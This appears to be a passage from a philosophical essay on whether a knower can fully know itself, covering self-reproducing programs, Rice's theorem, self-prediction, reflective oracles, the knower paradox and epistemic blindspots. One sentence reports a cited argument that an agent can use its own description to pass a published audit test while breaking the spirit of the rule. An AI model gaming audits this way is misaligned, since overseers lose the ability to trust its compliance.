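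| Gonda and colleagues | In their toy world, learning an object's exact state by a repeatable measurement without complete initial information | Only with better initial information |

The outside observer in Breuer's case is a doctor who might, in principle, distinguish every state of her patient's body. She cannot distinguish every state of the room that contains them both, but a colleague next door might. Someone might likewise distinguish every state of a still larger system, as long as they are outside it.

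Every observer is inside the universe, so if all observers satisfy proper inclusion, none of them can distinguish all of the universe's present states. Breuer discusses what this means for theories that are supposed to be true of everything. This limit on each observer does not imply that some particular truth is hidden from everyone. Each observer cannot distinguish states that differ only outside that observer or in how the observer is correlated with other things, so two observers in different places may miss different facts, and each may know facts the other misses.

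## Programs that possess their own complete description

A system can have a complete description of its own program, despite the limits on modelling its present state. Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938) states that a program can obtain its own complete text and use it in any way its programmer chooses. Moschovakis (2010) reports in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that Kleene proved it in the last two lines of a section of a short note. When students asked how he had found the proof, Kleene replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with one of the assumptions.

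### Kleene's theorem

According to the theorem, for any task that a computer can carry out on two pieces of text, some program carries out that task on its own text and any input it receives. If the task is comparing the two texts, the program prints 1 when its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, calls this a self-recognising program.

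Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, gives a short proof. Call the task A.

1. Write a program F that turns the text of any program M into the text of a new program. Given an input w, the new program runs M on M's own text, calls the output r, and then does A on r and w.
2. Run F on its own text. The output is the text of a program, which we can call R. Given an input w, R runs F on F's own text, calls the output r, and then does A on r and w.
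3. By step 2, running F on F's own text produces the text of R. So r is the text of R.
4. R therefore does A on its own text and w.

F always finishes, because it only writes out the new program and never runs it.

Yanofsky derives the theorem from a diagonal table. Programs label both the rows and the columns, and the entry in row M, column t is the program whose text M outputs when given the text of t. The diagonal entries come from running each program on its own text, and step 1 alters them by attaching task A. The altered diagonal is a row of the table because F is itself a program, whereas in Cantor's proof the altered diagonal has no row. The alteration then has a fixed point, R, by the positive reading of Lawvere's theorem. The four steps also work for tasks that depend on how a text is written, which Lawvere's theorem does not cover.

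### A program that prints itself

Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```
parts = ['print("parts =", parts)', 'for p in parts: print(p)']
print("parts =", parts)
for p in parts: print(p)
```

The first line stores two pieces of text in a list named "parts". The second prints that name, an equals sign and the list, with its brackets and quotation marks, which reproduces the first line. The third prints each piece of text without its quotation marks. The pieces are copies of the second and third lines, so the program prints all three of its own lines.

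The stored text serves as data inside quotation marks and as instructions outside them. The mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea for a machine that builds copies of itself. The machine follows a blueprint to build a new machine, then copies the blueprint without following it and gives the copy to the new machine. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, recalls that von Neumann's design answered the argument that no physical system could make an extra copy of itself without destroying itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* derives the quine and von Neumann's machine from Kleene's theorem.

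The program avoids infinite nesting because the list does not contain a copy of the line that stores it. Excluding line breaks, the program has 110 characters, and the list holds only 47 of them. A full copy would leave no room for anything else, so the program stores part of its text and generates the rest by putting quotation marks around what it has stored. Royce's perfect map, by contrast, had to contain a full picture of itself.

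Fenner notes that in Kleene's theorem no machine starts with its own description on its tape, and R spends the first part of its run computing it. This need not take long. Jones uses a small programming language with no loops or tests, in which every program stops after a fixed number of steps. Even there, a short opening passage can assign the text of the whole program, including the passage itself, to a variable.

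### Case's robot

In *Machine Self-Reference And The Theater Of Consciousness*, the computer scientist John Case considers the argument that a machine cannot contain a complete model of itself because each model would have to contain another without end, like Royce's maps. Case replies that a machine can make the model outside itself.

He imagines a robot with a transparent front, facing a mirror and a writing board. The robot can see its whole mechanism, which is also its program, in the mirror. It copies this onto the board, correcting for the mirror's reversal, and can then carry out whatever computation its builder chose on the copy. Case's web page *Machine Self-Reference* describes the copy as a complete low-level self-model and explains that it requires no infinite regress because the copy is outside the robot.

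The copy can also be part of the robot. Case later attaches the mirror and the board to the robot's front, making them part of a new robot. The copy still shows the complete mechanism, because the writing on the board is not part of the mechanism. A program built by Kleene's method likewise assembles its text in working memory, inside the machine. The regress would start only if the copy also had to show everything written on the board, including itself.

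So the robot has its program but may lack its present state. While it copies, its arm moves and the board fills up. It can correctly write "There are forty-one lines on this board, including this one", but if it writes the exact position of its arm, the arm will have moved before it finishes. Case's web page calls the self-model that an ordinary program can obtain "quiescent", meaning it describes the program at rest.

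A machine may be able to describe its whole state at a given moment if it can finish the description later. Wolpert proves this for an imaginary universe that follows computable laws and contains an all-purpose computer whose memory can grow without limit. For any length of time chosen in advance, some program will take a complete description of everything outside the computer and calculate the state of the entire universe after that time, including the computer's own state. The proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem to give the program its own text.

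A computer can simulate itself without having to simulate itself simulating itself for ever. Suppose that simulating any process takes ten times as long as the process itself. If the computer starts at noon, it finishes simulating its first minute at 12:10. In that simulated minute, the simulated computer has time to simulate only six seconds. In those six seconds, the computer at the next level simulates six-tenths of a second. After twelve levels, less than a tenth of a billionth of a second remains, which is too short for an ordinary computer to perform a single step. So the series ends, and at 12:10 the computer has a complete description of its state at 12:01, though its state has changed since then.

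Kleene's theorem doesn't imply that every knower has a description of its own program. Case points out that the theorem fails in some unnatural programming systems that can still compute everything computable. He also notes that people cannot see their own nerve cells or the chemistry between them. According to Svozil, finding a complete theory of a system is a separate problem, because no general method can work out the rules behind observed behaviour. Case's robot can read its mechanism only because its front is transparent. But if robots like Case's count as knowers, the missing-fact claim cannot rest on a knower's ignorance of its own program.

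Fenner's claim that, by this theorem, machines "can be made self-aware" is too strong. A program built by Kleene's method has its own text, but it need not treat the text as its own. A patient could likewise study her own medical file, identified only by a number, without realising it was hers. The programmer can add the line "The text stored here is the text of this program", and by the theorem, that line will be true. But the self-recognising program doesn't need the line, because it only compares two texts.

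A program can still make use of its own text. Case describes a game in which one player names a rule that sets a limit, such as "a thousand times the program's length in bits". The other player must write a program that accepts more whole numbers than the limit, but not infinitely many. The program can obtain its own text, measure its length, apply the rule and accept every whole number from 0 up to the result. A program 5,000 bits long would accept 5,000,001 numbers, one more than the limit, even though it is too short to contain a list of them.

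### What Rice's theorem denies

Having its own text does not give a program a list of everything it will do. Svozil warns that a complete theory of oneself does not make one omniscient, because a system can follow fixed rules and still be unpredictable in some respects.

The best-known general limit here is a theorem that the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of a program's behaviour, meaning what the program outputs for each input. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not, as with outputting 7 whatever the input. Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of this kind. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which a computer can easily check.

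Yanofsky proves Rice's theorem from Kleene's. Suppose some procedure could always tell whether a program outputs 7 whatever the input. We could then write a program that obtains its own text and runs the procedure on it. If the verdict is yes, the program outputs 8, and if the verdict is no, it outputs 7. The verdict is wrong in both cases, so there is no such procedure.

Fenner proves a version of the halting theorem in the same way. Both proofs need a program that has its own complete text, because without it, the program could not run the procedure on itself. These theorems are therefore not evidence that a system cannot have a complete description of its own program.

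*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) applies the construction to auditing. It argues that if auditors publish an exact test, an agent can use its own description to pass the test while violating the spirit of the rule.

Rice's theorem shows only that no single procedure can decide the question for all programs. For a particular program, it doesn't prevent anyone, including the program itself, from settling the question. It also allows a procedure that is always right when it gives a verdict but sometimes gives none.

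For example, we can write a program that proves that it will stop. Let the programming language contain basic commands that always finish, such as joining two texts. Let it also contain choices between commands, and loops that repeat a number of times fixed before the loop begins. Any program written entirely in this language must stop. Our program does the following:

1. It builds its own text by Kleene's method, which needs no loops.
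2. It goes through the text once from beginning to end and checks that every command is of a permitted kind.
3. If they all are, it prints "This program stops" and gives the reason for each command. Otherwise it prints "No verdict".

The loop in step 2 has a fixed length, because the text does not grow while the program checks it. We can write all three steps using only permitted commands, so the program passes its own check, prints a correct proof that it stops, and stops.

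The same check gives no verdict on some programs that stop. For example, a program might test 1001, 1002 and so on, with no limit set in advance, until it finds a prime. It stops at 1009, but the check does not permit its loop.

Case calls general facts about one's own behaviour higher-level self-knowledge. His example for a person is being grumpy on 85% of mornings, and for a machine it is "I compute a strictly increasing mathematical function". He thinks a machine could prove such facts about itself if it had its own program and a powerful, correct mathematical theory.

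Fenner describes a program that searches through every proof in a mathematical system and stops if it finds a proof that the program itself will run for ever. If it found one, it would stop, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, the program runs for ever and the system cannot prove that it does. But anyone who trusts the system to prove only truths can follow this reasoning and learn that the program never stops. A second program could print the same conclusion if it were given the same assumption.

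### The eye in the mirror

A critic may object that Case's mirror doesn't solve the original problem. When a woman sees her eye in a mirror, it is just another thing she sees, and the eye doing the seeing still doesn't appear. Similarly, the writing on the robot's board is another thing the robot reads, and the mechanism doing the reading is not on the board.

But the eye in the mirror is the same eye that is looking. If she covers that eye with her hand, she loses part of her view. Like the eye surgeon, she can learn the facts about her eye without seeing it directly. If the critic thinks some fact about the eye is still missing, he should say what it is. The robot's board lists the parts that read the board along with the rest, so it leaves out nothing about the program.

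The difference between a thing and its description doesn't make a subject harder to know than anything else. The critic may reply that a description of reading is not reading, but a description of a stone is not a stone either, and nobody concludes that part of the stone must be unknowable.

He could instead agree that no fact about the eye is missing and say he only meant that she sees the mirror, and everything in it, from where her eye is. This is true, and no mirror could change it, but it is only a claim about position. A photographer who takes a picture of herself in a shop window also takes it from where she is standing, and the picture may still show her clearly.

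The critic has a better case for the uncaught-act claim. Light takes about two billionths of a second to travel from her face to a mirror 30 cm away and back, so she sees her eye as it was slightly earlier. If she looks from one of her eyes to the other in the mirror, she never sees them move. A friend beside her can see the movement, and she can see it herself if she replaces the mirror with a phone camera whose picture lags slightly.

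## Self-prediction and the knower paradox

A program that has its own complete text may still be unable to predict what it will do, because the prediction can change its behaviour. Suppose a program must print "yes" or "no" at 11:59 to predict whether it will ring a bell at noon. Its instructions are to ring the bell if it printed "no" and stay silent if it printed "yes", so either prediction will be false. In the fan's table, swapping the diagonal entries gave a row that was false of the fan. This program makes the swap itself, and the swapped value is whether the bell actually rings.

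An engineer who reads "no" at 11:59 knows the bell is about to ring. The program could reach the same conclusion and store it in memory that doesn't affect the bell. The limit therefore applies only to the forecast that controls the bell. A program that acted against every conclusion it reached about the bell, wherever it stored that conclusion, could never correctly predict whether the bell would ring, but the engineer still could.

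### Predictions that their subject can learn

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no calculating machine can predict all of its own future, even if the laws of classical physics hold exactly. According to Svozil's *Physical Unknowables*, Popper compared the problem to that of Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who writes his autobiography so slowly that he falls further behind his life with every volume. The comparison applies to a machine that has to keep up with itself, but Shandy could still describe any particular day if he lived long enough to reach it.

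In the 1960s Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, made a different argument about human choices. Suppose a woman's brain works as mechanically as a clock, and a scientist who has scanned it predicts that she will order soup. If she never learns of the prediction, it may be correct. If she reads and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist scanned, and she may order something else. The scientist could allow for this with a prediction that would be correct if she believed it, but that prediction might be wrong if she did not. MacKay concluded that she is never obliged to accept a detailed prediction of her own choice, because its truth depends on whether she accepts it.

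Takács, who traces the argument to Popper, MacKay and the philosopher Michael Scriven, concludes that an all-knowing predictor cannot exist and that scientific determinism contradicts itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* distinguishes predictive determinism, the view that every event is foreseeable, from metaphysical determinism, the view that the past leaves only one way for the future to go. The bell program follows fixed rules, so it does not threaten metaphysical determinism. It threatens predictive determinism only if the forecast must come from the program itself.

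Scriven imagined two agents, Predictor and Avoider. Predictor has all the data, laws and calculating power needed to predict other people's choices. Avoider has the same resources and wants above all to escape prediction. Predictor keeps the prediction secret, but Avoider can repeat the calculation, learn the answer and do something else.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in this argument. Avoider needs time to repeat Predictor's calculation, and Predictor needs time to work through Avoider's calculation, which includes that repetition. Either can finish if the amount of calculation the other does is fixed in advance, but it does not follow that both can finish when they compete with each other.

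### Forecasts that come true when announced

The bell program can make only two forecasts, whereas a forecast that is a probability can take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose an app tells Leo every evening how likely he is to go running the next morning. If it announces 0, he is stung and runs with probability 0.9. Higher numbers make him complacent, and if it announces 1, he runs with probability only 0.3. In general, if it announces p, he runs with probability r(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

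An announcement is correct if it equals the probability it brings about, so p = 0.9 − 0.6p. Solving this gives p = 0.5625. If the app announces 0.5625 every evening, Leo will run on about nine mornings out of sixteen, as forecast.

The app can find this number by trial and error. If it first announces 0.5, Leo runs with probability 0.6. Announcing 0.6 gives 0.54, then 0.54 gives 0.576, and 0.576 gives 0.5544. The results approach 0.5625 from both sides.

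If the probability r(p) that someone acts after hearing forecast p varies continuously with p, at least one forecast is correct. The difference r(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must be zero somewhere. Even a perfectly contrary person, with r(p) = 1 − p, has the correct forecast 0.5. But Leo learns less from a probability than he would from a definite prediction. He can know that "You will run with probability 0.5625" is true without knowing whether he will run tomorrow.

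The guarantee fails if the response jumps. Suppose Leo always runs if the app announces less than 0.5 and always stays in bed otherwise, so his probability of running jumps from 1 to 0 without passing through 0.5. Any number below 0.5 is wrong because he will certainly run, and any other number is wrong because he certainly won't.

A correct forecast becomes possible again if Leo changes his behaviour at that single point. If he tosses a fair coin to decide whether to run whenever the app announces exactly 0.5, he runs with probability 0.5, as announced. If the jump were at 0.3 instead, he would have to run with probability 0.3 when the app announced 0.3.

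### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, turned this repair into a general method. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. Theirs takes any program M and number p, and returns whether the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p. M may consult the oracle, even about M's own output. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals p, in which case it may answer at random.

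Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output 0, so yes would be wrong. If the oracle always said no, the program would always output 1, so no would be wrong. The oracle must therefore say yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

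If the same program queried the oracle about 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time, so that the program would output 1 the other 30%. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle meets these conditions for all such programs at once, provided each is certain to stop and output 0 or 1.

A program with such an oracle can determine how likely it is to output 1. The contrary program could query whether this probability exceeds 0.49 and get a definite yes, then query whether it exceeds 0.51 and get a definite no. But it cannot determine the result of a particular run in advance, because the oracle answers each question with fresh randomness.

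Fallenstein and colleagues applied reflective oracles to Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match. Suppose both players are programs that have each other's source code. If each simulates the other to predict its move, both run for ever, the difficulty Lewis and Richardson found. With a reflective oracle, each player can ask the oracle about the other instead. Players that use the answers to choose their best move reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time.

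Later work extended the method to agents that have to learn. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers a predictor that receives a sequence of 0s and 1s and combines the forecasts of many hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. If the hypotheses use an ordinary oracle, the best such predictor cannot be computed with that same oracle. A stronger oracle only adds more hypotheses and makes the prediction problem harder.

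With a reflective oracle, the predictor is one of its own hypotheses. If a hypothesis has a ten-bit description, the predictor assigns any outcome at least 1/1,024 of the probability the hypothesis assigns it. A hypothesis can also use the predictor's own forecasts. For example, it may state that every second digit repeats the one before it and use the predictor's forecasts for the other digits. Kusum uses hypotheses like this to prove that the predictor will learn such a pattern even if no program could generate the other digits.

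*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. They begin uncertain about themselves and learn how they tend to act from the same evidence they use to learn about the world. An agent that meets an exact copy of itself can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so it may cooperate in a game where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that the agents' hypotheses include the true one, which contains the agents themselves.

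Nobody can build a reflective oracle as an ordinary exact device. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that reflective oracles allow algorithms to predict their own behaviour, which diagonal arguments would normally rule out, and constructs strategies for players who don't know the game they are playing. These strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can approximate them ever more closely, but without a known bound on the remaining error. Reflective oracles therefore show that self-prediction is consistent if the forecasts are probabilities, but not that any actual agent can achieve it.

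### The knower paradox

Knowledge can fail in the same way as a forecast. Let D be the sentence "Nora knows that D is false." In any theory that contains arithmetic and a word for Nora's knowledge, Gödel's method of numbering sentences provides a sentence like this. Two rules about knowledge seem hard to deny:

- **Truth:** if Nora knows that something is so, then it is so.
- **Proof:** if we can prove something, then Nora, who can follow any proof, knows it.

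Together they lead to a contradiction:

1. Suppose D. Then Nora knows that not-D, because that is what D states.
2. By the truth rule, not-D. This contradicts the supposition.
3. So not-D, and we have proved it without any remaining assumption.
4. By the proof rule, Nora knows that not-D.
5. But that is what D states, so D. This contradicts step 3.

The logicians David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the paradox in 1960, after analysing a puzzle about a teacher who announces a surprise test. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow, 2023) reports that in 1963 Montague used the sentence "Nora does not know this" to show that the truth and proof rules alone are inconsistent. The 1960 version replaces the proof rule with two narrower assumptions, that Nora knows the truth rule and that she knows whatever follows in arithmetic from something she knows.

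The first three steps use only the truth rule to show that D is false, and therefore that Nora does not know that it is false. Her brother can follow these steps and know that D is false. So he can know a truth about Nora that she cannot, as the missing-fact claim requires.

*Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* proves the general form of this step. Suppose a judge accepts some statements, rejects others and gives no verdict on the rest, without ever making a mistake. If a statement is true exactly when the judge doesn't accept it, the judge can't accept it, since it would then be false. So the statement is true, and the judge can't reject it either and must give no verdict. The paper adds that an error-free judge may give no verdict even when the available information settles the matter, so the lack of a verdict doesn't by itself prove that the information is lacking.

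The proof rule turns this limit into a paradox, because Nora can follow the three short steps as easily as her brother can, and she has no reason to doubt any of them. If she accepts the conclusion because of the proof, it is hard to say what her belief lacks that his has. But if she knew that D was false, D would be true.

### Ways out of the paradox

Almost everyone keeps the truth rule. De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*, report little agreement about what to change instead. They judge proposals by three standards from the philosopher Susan Haack. A solution must give a consistent theory, offer a reason other than the paradox itself for rejecting a principle, and block the related paradoxes without blocking reasoning we want to keep.

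One option is to deny that Nora knows everything she can prove from what she knows. In *Non-Classical Knowledge*, Jerzak (2017) lists Stephen Maitzen and Gabriel Uzquiano among those who doubt this principle. Jerzak finds the doubt hard to accept, because the paradox needs only a short proof from one thing Nora knows, and only forgetfulness or tiredness could keep her from following it.

The other traditional option, which Charles Cross prefers, is to deny that Nora knows the truth rule in every case. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) shows that weakening the assumption that she does is enough to restore consistency. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb gives this option some independent support. Suppose Nora is a machine whose knowledge consists of the theorems of arithmetic. Löb showed that arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S" only for sentences S that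 it can already prove, so such a machine could be entirely reliable without being able to prove that it was. But human knowledge is not a list of theorems, so the result gives only limited guidance about people.

A third approach splits the word "know" into levels. Level-1 knowledge covers only sentences that don't mention level-1 or higher knowledge, level-2 knowledge also covers sentences about level 1, and so on. If D is about level-1 knowledge, level-1 knowledge cannot cover it, so D is false, and Nora can know this at level 2. Gorbow objects that a hierarchy makes it hard to reason about knowledge in general. For example, it is hard to state that one person knows everything another does.

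Gorbow keeps a single word for knowledge and changes the truth rule to "If Nora knows a sentence, that sentence is true", where "true" has its own axioms. In his system, we may infer S from "S is true" only if we have proved that S is true without relying on a supposition. Step 2 makes this inference under the supposition of D, so the derivation stops there. Gorbow proves that the resulting theory is consistent, even though it applies to all sentences, including those about knowledge.

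Jerzak changes the logic instead. He allows a sentence to have the value ½, between false and true. Deriving a contradiction from D then shows only that D is not fully true, since D may have the value ½. Step 3 therefore fails, and he can keep the rules about knowledge. He finds this approach more convincing for everyday talk about knowledge than for mathematical knowledge, which depends on what ideal reasoners could prove.

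The paradox shows different things about Nora depending on which solution is right. If Maitzen or Cross is right, D is false and she really cannot know that it is. On the solution with levels, she can know that D is false in another sense of "know". If Jerzak is right, "D is false" is not a full truth, so she misses nothing by not knowing it.

### A knower that knows what it knows

The paradox does not make complete knowledge of one's own knowledge impossible. Logicians have long used a system called S5, which has four main principles. The knower knows whatever follows from what it knows, and whatever it knows is true. When it knows something, it knows that it knows it, and when it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't.

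A small example shows that these principles don't contradict each other. Nora can see that one coin shows heads, but a cup covers a second coin, so she can't rule out either of two situations, one where it shows heads and one where it shows tails. Let "Nora knows" mean "it is true in every situation she can't rule out". In both situations, she knows that the first coin shows heads, she doesn't know which side the second coin shows, and she knows both of these facts about her knowledge. All the principles of S5 are true in this example.

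Both rules that led to the paradox also hold in S5, which lacks only the sentence D. "Nora knows" is attached to a sentence in S5, as "not" is, and S5 has no numbering that would allow a sentence to refer to itself.

A sentence about the hidden coin can resemble D without producing the paradox. Let E be "The hidden coin shows heads". If the coin shows tails, E is false and Nora doesn't know that it is false, so E and "Nora knows that not-E" are both false. If it shows heads, E is true but "Nora knows that not-E" is still false. She can't tell these cases apart, so she doesn't know that the two sentences have the same truth value. The paradox arises only if she can prove that they do.

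Few people satisfy the last principle of S5. A man who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia doesn't know that it is, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. But S5 shows that failures like his do not follow from the nature of knowledge alone. The trouble with D comes from combining knowledge with a language rich enough to refer to its own sentences.

### Blindspots

Even a knower that satisfies S5 has truths it cannot know. Suppose it is raining in Lima but Nora doesn't know it. Then the sentence "It is raining in Lima and Nora does not know that it is" is true. If she knew this sentence, she would know both halves. Knowing the first half would make the second half false, but she can't know something false. So she can't know the sentence, although anyone else may.

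Roy Sorensen developed the idea of an epistemic blindspot in his 1982 dissertation. *Hope, knowledge, and blindspots* (Dodd, 2015) defines a blindspot for someone at a given time as a consistent proposition that the person cannot know at that time. Sorensen used blindspots as counterexamples to predictive determinism. Suppose someone correctly predicts that Nora will miss her train because she doesn't know that her clock is slow. If she learned of the prediction in time, she would correct the clock. The next day she can know that the prediction was true.

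Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, proves that S5 has no other kind of unknowable truth. Every unknowable statement is equivalent to itself joined with the claim that the knower does not know it, so it is a fixed point of the function that adds this claim to a statement. Yamada also shows that in S5 every such truth eventually becomes false if someone keeps announcing it to the knower. In the rain example, one announcement is enough.

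Joining two blindspots with "or" can give something knowable. Suppose a reliable friend tells Nora that it is raining in Lima or in Quito, but not which. She can then know that either it is raining in Lima and she doesn't know it, or it is raining in Quito and she doesn't know it. She therefore knows that there is at least one truth she doesn't know. She could write down both candidates, and she would need only a weather report to decide between them.

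The fact a person doesn't know can be about what someone else knows. If Ben knows the code to a safe and Ana doesn't know that he knows it, Ben can know both of these facts, but Ana can't know both.

Some blindspots are shared by everyone. Suppose Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died and nobody ever knows it. Then "Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, and nobody ever knows it" is a truth that nobody can know. This is the logician Frederic Fitch's paradox, which implies that if every truth can be known, every truth is known. *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) argues that people can suppose or believe such a sentence but cannot coherently treat it as a candidate for knowledge. If so, philosophers who define truth by what people could verify can deny that their principle that every truth can be known applies to it. Either way, the unknowable truth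 is about Caesar's hair and the limits of historical research, and Caesar could not know it any more than we can.

### Ann and Bob

In work on game theory, Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found a limit that involves two people. They showed that a contradiction follows if Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. To assume something, in their sense, is to hold it as one's strongest belief, one that implies all one's other beliefs.

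*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* derives the contradiction from a fixed-point result. Ann and Bob can each be in various states of mind. Let x be Ann's actual state, and let q be the statement that Ann considers possible at least one state of Bob's in which he considers her actual state possible. Roughly, q means that she thinks Bob may have her right. The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes p, where p is some statement about her state of mind. Then she considers at least one state of Bob's possible, and in each of these he considers possible exactly those states of Ann's in which p is true.
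2. If p is true in x, then Bob considers x possible in all of these states, so q is true in x.
3. If q is true in x, then Bob considers x possible in at least one of these states, so p is true in x.
4. So p is true in x exactly when q is.
5. Now let p be "not q". Then "not q" is true in x exactly when q is, which is a contradiction.

Ann therefore cannot believe that Bob assumes "not q". If we replace "not" in step 5 with another operation on statements, step 4 gives a fixed point of that operation, as in Lawvere's theorem, which the paper treats as the one-person version of the argument. The belief is impossible in the original case because "not" has no fixed point. Brandenburger and Keisler also constructed a model in which somebody can assume each of a restricted range of statements formed without "not".

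According to Yamada, Bob may assume the troublesome statement even though Ann can never believe that he does. An onlooker could then know something about Bob that Ann can't. Yamada contrasts this with the case of the rain in Lima, where someone out of touch with her own beliefs might manage to believe "It is raining, and I don't believe it", though she could not know it. Being out of touch with her own beliefs wouldn't help Ann, because the diagonal argument doesn't depend on her awareness of them.

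### Whether an unknowable truth makes the subject elusive

These arguments give the missing-fact claim its first real support. Anyone who doesn't know some truth has a blindspot, because they cannot know the conjunction of that truth and the fact that they don't know it. The proof assumes only that whatever is known is true and that anyone who knows a conjunction knows each part of it. If the sentence D is also legitimate and ordinary logic applies to it, even a knower who was ignorant of nothing else could not know that D is false. Neither argument depends on a weakness specific to human minds.

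However, we learn very little about the knower from the truths that these proofs provide. Nora can know the second half of her blindspot, that she doesn't know whether it is raining in Lima, and if she satisfies S5 she does know it. The fact she lacks is about the weather. The falsity of D is at least a fact about Nora, but it is only the fact that she does not know that D is false. Her brother learns nothing else about her by knowing this, and this fact would not help someone searching for the knower that Hume could not find.

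The limits apply to Nora's brother too. He can't know that the sentence "Nora's brother knows that this sentence is false" is false, but Nora can. Neither of them is harder to know than the other. If such truths made a subject elusive, anyone who didn't know the weather in Lima would be elusive to themselves but not to people who did know it.

Others can know something about Nora that she can't, but this does not depend on her thinking of herself as "I", so it is not the asymmetry at issue. Suppose Nora has lost her memory and forgotten her name. She reads in a newspaper that it is raining in Lima and that a woman in Oslo called Nora doesn't know it. She doesn't realize that the report is about her, yet she can't come to know that all of it is true, because as soon as she learns about the rain, the rest is false.

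## Elusiveness as a fact about points of view

On the rival view, a knower is missing from what she sees much as a pinhole camera's hole is missing from the camera's pictures. The camera's geometry shows why the hole must be missing and what follows from that.

### What a pinhole camera leaves out

A pinhole camera is a dark box with a tiny hole in the front and film at the back. We measure positions from the hole, with X as the distance to the right, Y the distance up and Z the distance straight ahead. If the film is a distance f behind the hole, a point at (X, Y, Z) appears in the picture at (fX/Z, fY/Z), once we turn the picture the right way up. If f is 50 mm, a street lamp 1 m to the right, 2 m up and 4 m ahead appears 12.5 mm to the right of the picture's centre and 25 mm above it.

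The hole is at (0, 0, 0), where the formula gives 0/0, which has no value. We can't fix this by choosing a value. Light reaches the film only through the hole, so the hole lies on every line of sight. Every point between the lamp and the hole appears where the lamp does, and every point between the hole and a window straight ahead appears at the centre. Since the hole is at the end of both lines, it would have to appear in both places, and everywhere else in the picture too.

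A camera's picture therefore necessarily omits the camera's own hole, whatever the value of f and wherever the camera stands, but another camera can photograph that hole. Suppose a second camera of the same kind faces the first, and the first camera's hole is level with the second's, 2 m ahead of it and 0.5 m to its right. The first hole appears in the second camera's picture, 12.5 mm to the right of the centre. The second hole is missing from that picture but appears in the first camera's. A photographer with both pictures can see where each camera stood, including her own.

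### Every view misses something

Two sentences that sound alike make very different claims:

- Every view misses something.
- Something is missing from every view.

Suppose Marta, Jonas and Elif go for a walk, and each photographs the other two. In the table, 1 means that the person appears in the photograph.

| | Marta | Jonas | Elif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's photograph | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jonas's photograph | 1 | 0 | 1 |
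| Elif's photograph | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every photograph leaves someone out, but nobody is missing from all three. The altered diagonal is 1, 1, 1, which represents a photograph of all three friends that none of them took. The diagonal argument shows that each row differs from this one somewhere, but the place changes from row to row: Marta's differs at Marta, and Jonas's at Jonas. To prove that something is missing from every view, we would need a single column in which every row has a 0, and the diagonal argument does not provide one.

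Arguments for an elusive subject often move from the claim that each act of knowing leaves out its own subject to the claim that one subject is left out of every act. The change is easy to miss because "the subject" can be read either way. Suppose friends take turns photographing a walk. "The photographer is missing from every photograph" is true if it means that each photograph leaves out whoever took it, but it can sound as if one person is missing from the whole album. Rickles's argument that a new subject must split off whenever a self knows itself invites the same mistake. Even if a new subject did split off each time, the next one could know it, so no single subject would be unknown to all the others.

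The second sentence can be true of a limited range of views. If Marta takes every photograph on the walk, she is missing from all of them. Her situation is then closer to that of a knower, whose perceptions are all her own. But Marta can still learn what she looked like that day from Jonas, or from a stranger's photograph. The missing-fact claim requires a truth about Marta that she could not learn from any source, and the camera example gives no reason to think there is one.

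Wittgenstein seems to have had in mind a point of view that takes in the whole world, which leaves no position outside it for a second point of view. In A. W. Moore's example of the visual field, by contrast, a richer language could describe the viewer too, because the field belongs to a larger whole that includes her. Moore argues in *On Saying and Showing* that Wittgenstein's stronger claim requires that nobody can have access to such a whole.

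Moore asks whether a being with radically different capacities could put into words what we cannot. He answers that we have no proper grip on the idea of such a standpoint, so we cannot treat it as a real alternative to ours. But a limit that we all share would not make anyone harder to know from the inside than from the outside. Moore also holds that Wittgenstein's subject is a particular human being from an external point of view and the limit of the world from that person's own point of view, not an extra thing. He comments that this "sounds much headier than it really is". On his reading, a complete inventory of the world's contents would include the subject, listed as a human being.

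### Working back from a picture to the camera

Wittgenstein wrote that nothing in the visual field allows us to infer that an eye sees it. Photographs seem to be a counterexample, because surveyors can often calculate from a photograph where the camera stood.

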